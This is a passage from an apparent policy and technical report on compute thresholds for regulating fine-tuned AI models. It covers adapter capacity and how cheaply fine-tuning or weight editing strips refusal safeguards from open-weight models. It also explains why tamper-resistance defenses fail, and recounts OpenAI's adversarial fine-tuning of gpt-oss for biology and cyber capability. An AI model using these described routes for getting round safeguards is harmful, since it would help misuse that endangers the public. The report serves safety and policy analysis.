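| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2 | 50.0 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.3 |
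| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 49.6 | 12.2 |

R1-Zero improved most on problems that benefit from long reasoning and have answers a program can check. Its broad knowledge barely changed, and it got much worse at editing code, though DeepSeek restored that ability with further training for the final R1 model.

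DeepSeek gives the cost in chip-hours instead of FLOP, but a rough conversion is possible. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers to each question, which makes 5.3 million episodes. For each token, the model uses about 2N operations to write it, 2N to compare the result with an earlier version of the model, and 6N to train on it, where N is the 37 billion active parameters. If answers averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the whole run took about 2×10^22 FLOP. If every answer had reached the maximum length that DeepSeek allowed, it would have taken 7.8×10^22. (Both figures leave out attention, which could add noticeably to the total for answers this long.)

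The run therefore took roughly 0.6% to 2.4% of the 3.3×10^24 FLOP used in pre-training. Even the higher figure is about a fourteenth of the EU's one-third threshold for this model, and it is also below the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training that Scher and colleagues proposed. DeepSeek estimates that renting the chips would have cost $202,000, which is far more than a student renting a server could pay, but a small company could afford it.

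DeepSeek used full fine-tuning, but Thinking Machines Lab predicts that an adapter could replicate the result. The 5.3 million training episodes supply about 5.3 million bits, and a low-rank adapter on a model this size has more parameters than that. At 10,000 tokens per answer, the adapter version would take about 1.6×10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/70 of the one-third threshold.

The prediction seems plausible, but it extrapolates a long way from the models tested. Thinking Machines Lab and Morris et al. both ran their reinforcement-learning experiments on models with 8 billion parameters. *Tina* (2025) used adapters for reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's answers, which left less for the adapter to add.

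The 10-million-token run on Base A could not produce a gain like this by reinforcement learning. At 10,000 tokens per answer, the run would cover only 1,000 attempts and supply about 1,000 bits of information. Someone with that little compute would do better to train on worked solutions from a stronger model.

### When an adapter is full

Thinking Machines Lab gives two rough figures for estimating how much supervised training an adapter can absorb. Neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and language datasets usually contain about 1 bit of information per token. An adapter with P trained parameters would then be full after about 2P tokens. On a model with N parameters, training it that far would take

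4N × 2P = 8NP FLOP

For an adapter, the EU's one-third threshold is 2ND, where D is the number of pre-training tokens. A full adapter therefore falls short of the threshold by a factor of D/(4P), regardless of model size. The table shows this shortfall for models trained on 15 trillion tokens (all figures are calculated).

| Adapter | Trained parameters | Tokens until full | FLOP | Factor below the one-third threshold |
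|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, 8-billion-parameter model | 3 million | 6 million | 1.9×10^17 | 1.25 million |
| Rank 256, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.7 billion | 1.4 billion | 4.5×10^19 | 5,400 |
| Rank 16, Base A | 207 million | 414 million | 1.2×10^20 | 18,000 |
| Rank 256, Base A | 3.3 billion | 6.6 billion | 1.9×10^21 | 1,100 |

The rank-16 adapter on Base A can hold about 40 times the information in the 10-million-token run, so its capacity doesn't limit that run. DeepSeek used a much larger dataset, of about 800,000 examples, to teach smaller models to reason, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At an average of 5,355 tokens each, the examples total about 4.3 billion tokens. By this estimate, they would fit into a rank-256 adapter on Base A but not into a rank-16 one.

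The estimate assumes 2 bits per parameter, a figure that comes from synthetic datasets built to contain a known amount of information. Networks reach it only after very long training. If filling the rank-256 adapter on the smaller model took a hundred passes through the data, the compute would rise to 4.5×10^21 FLOP, still only about one-fiftieth of the threshold. The formula also leaves out the adapter's own matrices, which add another 13% at this rank.

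The figure of 1 bit per token is an upper limit on what a network needs to memorize a text word for word. An adapter that learns a general skill from the text needs less, so it could keep learning usefully for longer than the table suggests. If it stored only a tenth of a bit per token, the rank-256 adapter on the smaller model would fill after 14 billion tokens, which would take 4.5×10^20 FLOP of training.

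A "full" adapter can also keep learning. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can store only 16 billion bits, yet developers train such models on trillions of tokens because the models keep improving. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of capacity per training token, but it counts about 30 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the figure would be 0.2. The capacity estimate is best read as a guide to where an adapter starts to fall behind full fine-tuning, which the learning curves also show.

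The limit makes a useful adapter very unlikely to reach the one-third threshold. To reach it, a rank-256 adapter on the 8-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on over 5,000 times as many tokens as it can memorize. Anyone with that much compute would get more from full fine-tuning.

### Twenty billion tokens of code

The strongest evidence that adapters fall behind full fine-tuning comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They used both methods to train Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model on programming and mathematics. Continued pre-training used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction training used questions and answers, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They tried many learning rates for both adapters and full fine-tuning, and put adapters on all the main matrices.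 The scores below are the fraction of problems solved, on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics.

| Training | Best rank-256 adapter | Best full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pre-training | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics, continued pre-training | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| Code, instruction training | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics, instruction training | 0.634 | 0.642 |

In continued pre-training, the gap between full fine-tuning and the adapter grew with more data. Full fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of code scored 0.218, about the same as the adapter scored after 20 billion. An adapter uses two-thirds as much compute per token, so full fine-tuning reached that score with about 30% of the adapter's total compute (4 ÷ (20 × 2/3)). Adapters are therefore an inefficient way to teach a model a large new subject, even judged on compute alone.

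For code instruction, only the highest-rank adapter kept up with full fine-tuning. After four passes through the data, rank 16 scored 0.358 and rank 64 scored 0.417. The capacity estimate doesn't explain rank 64's shortfall, because a rank-64 adapter on this model can store about 320 million bits and the dataset has only 73 million tokens. Enough capacity seems to be necessary for an adapter to match full fine-tuning on a hard task, but not sufficient.

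To look for a reason in the weights, Biderman and colleagues took the difference between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one and calculated the rank needed to reproduce most of it. Even after training on 250 million tokens of code, that rank was 10 to 100 times higher than the ranks people usually choose for adapters. They point out that this shows only that full fine-tuning doesn't normally find a low-rank solution, and that one may still exist.

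The two sets of results disagree less than their titles suggest, because Thinking Machines Lab accepts that adapters fall behind in training that resembles pre-training. They differ mainly on how high the rank must be for ordinary instruction data. A modifier can address this by choosing a higher rank, which adds little compute and does not affect any threshold.

Adapters also damaged the model's other abilities less than full fine-tuning did. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.545 on three tests of common sense and school science, while the model with a rank-256 adapter averaged 0.617. Someone who wants to add one skill without losing others may therefore prefer an adapter for reasons other than cost. When the training data was mathematics, however, the rank-256 adapter damaged those abilities nearly as much as full fine-tuning did.

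### Merging one adapter after another

The capacity limit applies to a single adapter. A modifier can merge an adapter that has reached its limit into the model's weights, then train a new one. Two merged rank-16 adapters can make a change of rank 32, and 100 can make a change of rank 1,600, so a long enough series could in principle approach full fine-tuning. A second Baseten article (2025) explores continuously merging rank-1 adapters into a model, on the chips that run it, so that the model learns from feedback as people use it.

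Training about 5,400 full rank-256 adapters on the 8-billion-parameter model would use as much compute as the one-third threshold. The threshold would apply to that total only if the rule added successive modifications together, which the Commission's guidelines leave open. If different people trained and merged the adapters, each person's compute would be far below the threshold.

A long series of adapters may have a technical drawback. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weights that the two methods produce, partly using Biderman's models. They broke each weight matrix down into singular vectors, the independent directions along which it acts, each with its own strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made slight adjustments to the existing strong directions. Adapters added strong new directions unlike any of the old ones, which the paper calls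 intruder dimensions. Adapters of rank 256 still had intruder dimensions, but those trained on mathematics had none at rank 2,048.

These intruder dimensions cause much of an adapter's forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strength of these dimensions after training, the model got considerably better at predicting ordinary text and lost very little performance on its new task. When they fine-tuned models on many tasks in sequence, the intruder dimensions accumulated, and the adapted models tended to forget more of the earlier tasks than fully fine-tuned ones.

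This makes merging a series of adapters a less attractive way to add broad capability, though a modifier might still succeed by using high ranks, weakening the intruder dimensions or mixing in older data. The problem matters less for someone who wants a single dangerous skill and needs only one adapter.

### Elicitation and new knowledge

Fine-tuning can improve a test score by eliciting an ability that the base model already has but does not reliably show, or by teaching the model something it didn't know. An adapter is much better at elicitation than at teaching new knowledge, because elicitation takes so little information.

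R1-Zero seems to be mostly a case of elicitation. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the base model already had substantial potential for complex reasoning. Its pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek had unintentionally collected from the web.

The training method points the same way. DeepSeek calculated each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with those of the other 15 answers to the same question:

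advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 tries. At 0.01%, the chance is about 0.16%. Reinforcement learning therefore works mainly on problems the model already solves occasionally.

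The line between adding a new ability and making an old one reliable isn't sharp, though. As the model gets better at easier problems, it can start to solve harder ones, and it may combine steps it already knew into solutions it would almost never have found before. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH test, R1-Zero's score rose from about 55% to 90%. The distinction matters little to someone worried about what a model can do after fine-tuning.

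Before these experiments, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better and picking the best of several answers. For each technique, the paper estimated a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how much more training compute would have improved the model's score by the same amount. The 5-fold to 20-fold range that Heim and Koessler cite comes from these estimates.

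At the top of that range, Base A would match a model trained with 1.3×10^26 FLOP, which is above both the American and European thresholds (arithmetic). But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and each gain applies to particular tasks, so a technique that gives a 5-fold gain on mathematics might give none on biology. The estimates also predate R1-Zero and measure gains over models that had little training in reasoning. Developers who now train their models to reason before release have presumably already captured much of this gain, which leaves less for a downloader to elicit.

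New knowledge is harder to add, though how hard depends on the amount. In Biderman's results, an adapter learned poorly from 20 billion tokens of code. Ten million tokens, or roughly 75 books of 100,000 words each, would fit easily into the rank-16 adapter on Base A, by the capacity estimate. An adapter probably can't make Base A as broadly knowledgeable as a much larger model, but it might teach Base A a narrow technical subject if the modifier has the right texts and Base A is already good enough to use them.

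## Whether safeguards in released weights survive fine-tuning

Developers mainly rely on refusal training and data filtering to keep open-weight models from helping with dangerous tasks. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves its knowledge of the subject in the weights, so fine-tuning can remove the refusals without teaching the model anything new about the subject. Filtering removes text on a dangerous subject from the training data, so the model never learns much about it. Undoing filtering requires adding that knowledge, which adapters do less well.

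The experiments fit this distinction. Fine-tuning using little compute has removed refusals from open models since 2023, but models trained on filtered data have resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, 30 times as many as in the adapter run on Base A. Even the 305-million-token attack used only about 1/8,000 of 10^23 FLOP, so a compute threshold would miss an attack on either safeguard.

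### Removing refusals

Refusal training seems to change a model only superficially. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. A little more fine-tuning can restore the abilities it hides.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recounts the best-known early demonstration, in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on Meta's open Llama 2. Gomes cites a similar finding by the UK AI Security Institute that safeguards can be removed with a few dozen examples in a few minutes.

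If ten examples of 2,000 tokens each were enough for Base B, training an adapter on them for one pass would take 3.2×10^16 FLOP. That is 1/500 of the compute for the 10-million-token run and about one 390-millionth of the EU's one-third threshold for that model (arithmetic).

Some methods edit the weights directly, without training, so a count of training compute would put them at zero. A strict regulator might include the computation needed to work out the edit, but this is too small to matter for any threshold.

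In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how easily people can remove the safeguards from released models. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times removed them from Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, like Base A, in under ten minutes and without specialist hardware. Altered models from Meta and Google answered requests that the originals had been trained to refuse, including some about biological weapons and malware.

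The developer of the software behind the test said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. But CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the usual label for this kind of alteration, which also suggests that altered models are common.

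Neither company disputed the basic finding, according to Akerman's *Intelligence Alert*. Google called the removal of safeguards a familiar problem that affects every open model. Meta would not comment on the test but cited its policy of not releasing models that pose catastrophic risks unless it has taken measures to reduce those risks. For a model with published weights, those measures would have to be something other than refusals.

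A press test can show that an altered model answers, but not whether its answers would help anyone. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this problem by also measuring how much capability each model lost. They attacked 21 open-weight models with nine methods, searching for the most effective version of each method, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They discounted any attack that cut a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%.

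Every model had at least one attack that pushed its score above 0.74 within that limit. An attacker may fail at first and have to try again, which adds compute, but not enough to approach a threshold. Fifty repetitions of the 10-million-token run on Base A would take 1.4×10^20 FLOP, still 15,000 times below the one-third threshold.

Hossain and colleagues also found that without the 10% limit, some altered models looked very harmful but had lost much of their general ability. Counts of altered models therefore probably overstate how many are useful for difficult tasks. But a loss of a few percent would be little reassurance for a model as capable as Base B.

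### Weakening refusals by accident

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that training on harmless data could reduce a model's safety, and later work has confirmed it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia-style text and found that one of the stronger defenses against dangerous biology questions quickly stopped working. Hossain and colleagues treat such accidents as a separate threat, in which a developer adapts a model for an innocent purpose and the model starts giving harmful answers again.

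A company that trains Base B on 10 million tokens of cooking recipes might therefore make the model less likely to refuse a question about explosives. This complicates any rule that puts duties on people who remove safeguards. A rule that required intent would miss the recipe company, even though its model might be nearly as compliant as a deliberately altered one. If the rule depended on the effect instead, many small firms would fall under it without knowing. They could find out by testing the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, which would be far less work than the evaluation the EU requires for models with systemic risk.

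### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. Tamirisa and colleagues published a prominent version, TAR, in 2024 and tested it against attacks of up to 500 steps, where a step is one update of the weights after a batch of examples.

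Other researchers soon questioned how durable TAR was. In 2024 Qi and colleagues tested such defenses with up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, and many of their attacks succeeded in fewer. O'Brien and colleagues summarize this work and a 2025 study by Che and colleagues as finding that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning. TAR also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. In TamperBench, Hossain's team attacked the developers' released TAR model and four other models with added defenses. For each of the five, at least one attack method removed the model's refusals.

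How long a safeguard survives fine-tuning depends heavily on who tests it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers who propose a defense often report that it resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defenses, the best ones last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. One likely reason is that developers train a model against a narrow set of attacks, and outsiders try attacks that aren't in that set.

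Each step in the Deep Ignorance attacks covered about 30,500 tokens, so a run of 10 million tokens would be about 330 steps of that size. The best of these defenses might therefore last about as long as the afternoon's fine-tuning on Base A. Steps in other tests often cover much less text, so many of the defenses probably failed after fewer tokens.

Assessments from 2026 are similarly cautious:

- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats the figure of several hundred steps, and recommends assessing open-weight models by the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning.
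- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that major developers now use some of these techniques in their releases, but lists how well they work against real misuse as a key gap in the evidence.
- *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a model "unlearn" a subject, because these methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

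Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could train against a wider range of attacks, or build in resistance during pre-training. They also acknowledge that later training may never remove some knowledge deeply enough. In their view, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal require a lot of fine-tuning. So far it requires little, which supports the European Commission's decision to ignore refusals when it classifies a model.

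### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering the training data does better. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models were identical except for how their data was filtered, so the team could attribute differences between them to the filter.

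The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 specialist words and phrases. A small language model trained to recognize relevant documents could then review the flagged documents and let harmless ones through. The word list caught about 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but in a test that included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

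The stricter version removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, the small model reviewed flagged documents in the final stage, and the filter removed only 5.0% of documents there. Even the most compute-intensive filtering the team tried added less than 1% to training compute.

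The team tested models' knowledge of dangerous biology using harmless proxy questions. Because models can often guess the right option in a multiple-choice test, the team dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

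| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering removed nearly all measurable knowledge on the harder version of the test and about half on the multiple-choice version, while general ability barely changed.

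O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. They attacked each model four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with low-rank adapters, and reported the average. The filtered models resisted these attacks substantially throughout. Of the ten earlier studies they list, nine stopped before 1,600 steps and the longest ran for 3,000.

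The researchers also applied a leading defense called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. It trains low-rank adapters that scramble the model's internal processing of harmful material and leave other processing alone. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the other version of the test. Against fine-tuning, filtering was more than ten times as durable as these earlier defenses, and it survived the harmless fine-tuning that undid circuit breaking.

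This is evidence that 10 million tokens could not easily teach a model a narrow technical subject that its developer had kept out of its training data, since a modifier with 30 times as much text failed to do so on these models. But these models were small and had seen only 1/27 as many tokens as Base A, and a larger model may learn more from the same text. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might work better than theirs.

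Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and was considerably easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They argue that specialist facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn from almost any text to comply with a harmful request.

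Filtering training data therefore can't give a developer a model that keeps refusing after fine-tuning. Filtering may also be poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, the main concern of Executive Order 14409, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Even in biology, the result depends on how the filtering is done. According to Casper and colleagues, a filter that OpenAI used for its open-weight gpt-oss models was ineffective.

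### The attack in FLOP

By the 6ND rule, training one of the Deep Ignorance models took 2.3×10^22 FLOP. The team's own figure is higher, at 3.1×10^22, because it includes computation they repeated during training to save memory. The comparison with the one-third line uses the 6ND rule on both sides, so the repeated computation doesn't affect the ratio. All figures in the table are calculated.

| | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
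|---|---|---|
| 305 million tokens on the 6.9-billion-parameter model | 1.3×10^19 FLOP | 8.4×10^18 FLOP |
| Factor below 10^23 FLOP | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Factor below one-third of the model's training compute (7.5×10^21 FLOP) | 600 | 900 |

The filtered models thus resisted an attack that was large for the field, though it used very little compute compared with the legal thresholds. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. The models themselves were trained with less than the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as an indicator of a general-purpose model.

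A modifier could put back everything the filter removed without becoming a provider under the one-third criterion. If the removed documents were of average length, the stricter filter removed about 47 billion tokens. Full fine-tuning would take 183 billion tokens to reach the one-third threshold, so the removed documents would have to be almost four times the average length. Scientific papers are longer than most web pages, so the real total may be higher than 47 billion. Still, one-third of the original compute is an odd threshold for regulation if training with a quarter of the threshold amount could restore a whole dangerous subject.

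O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good training text to be a bigger obstacle than running 10,000 steps. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. But developing the public biology datasets and tests that the team used cost more than $200,000, and assembling truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. Casper and colleagues are less sure that obtaining data would be a serious bottleneck. If it is, the main obstacle to undoing a filter is one that a compute threshold doesn't measure.

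### When the information is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert would find hard to answer unaided but easy with the right passage from a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included that passage. Adding circuit breaking prevented them from doing so, which suggests that the two defenses complement each other. But no combination of the defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

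Putting a document into a prompt or connecting the model to a search engine involves no training, so neither adds to any count of training compute.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, in which case the model gives limited help. But a model may be able to explain the paper, or combine it with others, for someone who wouldn't understand it. Human experts search for technical answers more effectively than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that a model trained on a subject would also search better than a filtered one, though they know of no direct test in large models. If they are right, filtering would still be useful after the attacker goes online, because the filtered model would be worse at research.

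### What defenders gain from open weights

The freedom to change a model and run it privately also helps people who defend computer systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the analysis as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

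In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged real risks but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

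The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can do harm, though a closed provider could also have solved the problem by exempting a verified victim. The argument from safety research is stronger. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study what filtering changes inside them, which nobody outside a company could do through a chat window. These benefits have to be weighed against the fact that a developer can't recall published weights. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company reversed after outsiders found that it encouraged self-harm.

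Regulating modifiers is difficult because a security team that strips refusals from Base B to analyze malicious code makes the same change to the model as a criminal would. A duty that applied only to publishing the altered weights would interfere less with private defensive work than one that applied to every removal of refusals.

### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Gomes argues that restricting open weights would miss the real weakness, because Qi and colleagues also broke a closed model's safeguards through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Any company that lets customers fine-tune its models could face the same attack. Restriction might also push users toward unsupervised copies and foreign providers, and make countries without large data centers more dependent on a few foreign companies.

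Closed models share this weakness, but their providers have far more ways to respond. A provider can screen the training data, test the modified model, monitor its use and withdraw it. Hossain and colleagues note that defenses applied during or after fine-tuning depend on this kind of central control. Customers can still get past the screening by disguising harmful training data. But the provider still has the modified weights, so the EU guidelines give some reason to hold it responsible for the change.

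Because the most dangerous modifications take so little compute, Gomes would move some of the control into hardware, with chips that log training runs and limit the computing power available to unverified work. Such a system could plausibly detect a company training a new frontier model. It would have much more trouble detecting a ten-minute change on ordinary hardware, and methods that edit the weights without training would leave no run to log.

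Liability law may reach some modifiers more easily. Gomes notes that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, businesses that deploy a modified model can be liable for the harm it causes. A company that strips Base B's refusals and sells access to the result could owe compensation however little compute it used. Someone who uploads the same weights anonymously and for free would be much harder to hold responsible.

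## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned one of them to try to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared it with existing models. It did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below "High", its label for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. This finding contributed to the decision to publish. The comparison measured what gpt-oss could do after fine-tuning and didn't consider how much compute had been used to train it.

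In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of recent open models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests. This measures only the released version, which anyone with the weights can change. OpenAI's team wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with other models once its refusals were removed, and how much additional training could add to the possible harm. California's SB 1047 would have required the developers it covered to do something similar.

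### The simulated attacker

The attacker in the study has technical expertise, good reinforcement-learning infrastructure and a large compute budget (for example, seven figures in US dollars), and can collect specialist data. This attacker can't afford to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but is far better equipped than the student with a 10-million-token adapter. OpenAI also used its most effective reinforcement-learning methods, which few outsiders could match.

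The team worked on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without lowering its score on general science questions. They then trained it further in each of the two domains. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to High in that area and they doubted that a little fine-tuning would change that.

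### Biology

A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. Nobody can safely test this directly, so OpenAI used questions about steps that are hard to get right. It trained gpt-oss to answer biology questions while browsing the web, with extra practice on the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

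The table shows how the fine-tuned model compared with o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (practical know-how) | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (mistakes in procedures) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
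| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on biological threats) | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in unpublished procedures) | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Significantly higher |

The released model scored about 0% on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline. A developer who looked only at refusals would therefore have judged the model safe and missed the knowledge an attacker could get from it after fine-tuning. The model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even after the extra training.

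SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing the frontier.

OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool, so someone with much less money could probably have obtained a good part of it.

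### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity training improved the model much less. The team trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver finds a hidden piece of text by exploiting a deliberately flawed system. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where it had to carry out a whole attack, it never succeeded without hints. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of these tests.

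The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little, because the model didn't try it 74% of the time. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time or persisting with a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on these.

Other methods, including supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added no more than four percentage points. The team also estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. That many tries could be practical for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system. Repeated tries use compute when the model runs, so they would not count toward a training-compute threshold.

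### Adapter or full fine-tuning, and the one-third line

Wallace and colleagues don't say whether they changed all the weights or trained adapters. They used the same training software as for OpenAI's own reasoning models, which may mean they changed all the weights. An adapter might have done about as well, since adapters have matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, though on much smaller models.

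OpenAI doesn't give the compute in FLOP either, but the imagined attacker's budget of $1 million to $10 million allows a rough estimate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost about $202,000 and used an estimated 2×10^22 to 7.8×10^22 FLOP. At the same cost per FLOP, the attacker could afford between 10^23 and 3.9×10^24 FLOP, though OpenAI may have used less.

The EU's one-third line for gpt-oss depends on the model's original training compute, which the study doesn't disclose. For Base A the line is 2.1×10^24 FLOP, so the estimate runs from about a twentieth of the line to almost twice the line. An attacker near the top of that range could meet the Commission's criterion for becoming a provider, but would still use at most one twenty-fifth of the compute threshold in California's SB 53.

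### Whether "below o3" means "below High"

OpenAI's argument that fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High depends on the model being weaker than o3, and on o3 itself being below High. Both claims look sound in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had judged o3 to be well below High and fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3.

The margin was thinner in biology, where gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. METR (2025), a research organization that reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, describes o3 as close to the High threshold and above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. In July 2025, OpenAI had treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss did not reach High may well have been right, but it might be wrong if OpenAI even modestly underestimated what fine-tuning could achieve.

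OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR says OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent ones. The changes included correcting a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' ability and adding training data closer to that test. These changes improved the study, and METR's review is evidence that the team seriously tried to find the model's limits.

The remaining urgent recommendation was to set clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment, and later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It didn't disclose the thresholds or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can't check how far gpt-oss or o3 was from High, although they can compare the two models.

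OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and didn't ask it to judge whether to publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft.

OpenAI's tests also did not cover stronger attackers. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights, which others then modify further. Even if the start-up had no harmful purpose, someone who fine-tuned its model would begin with more capability than OpenAI had tested, without paying for the start-up's training.

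### How long the result lasts

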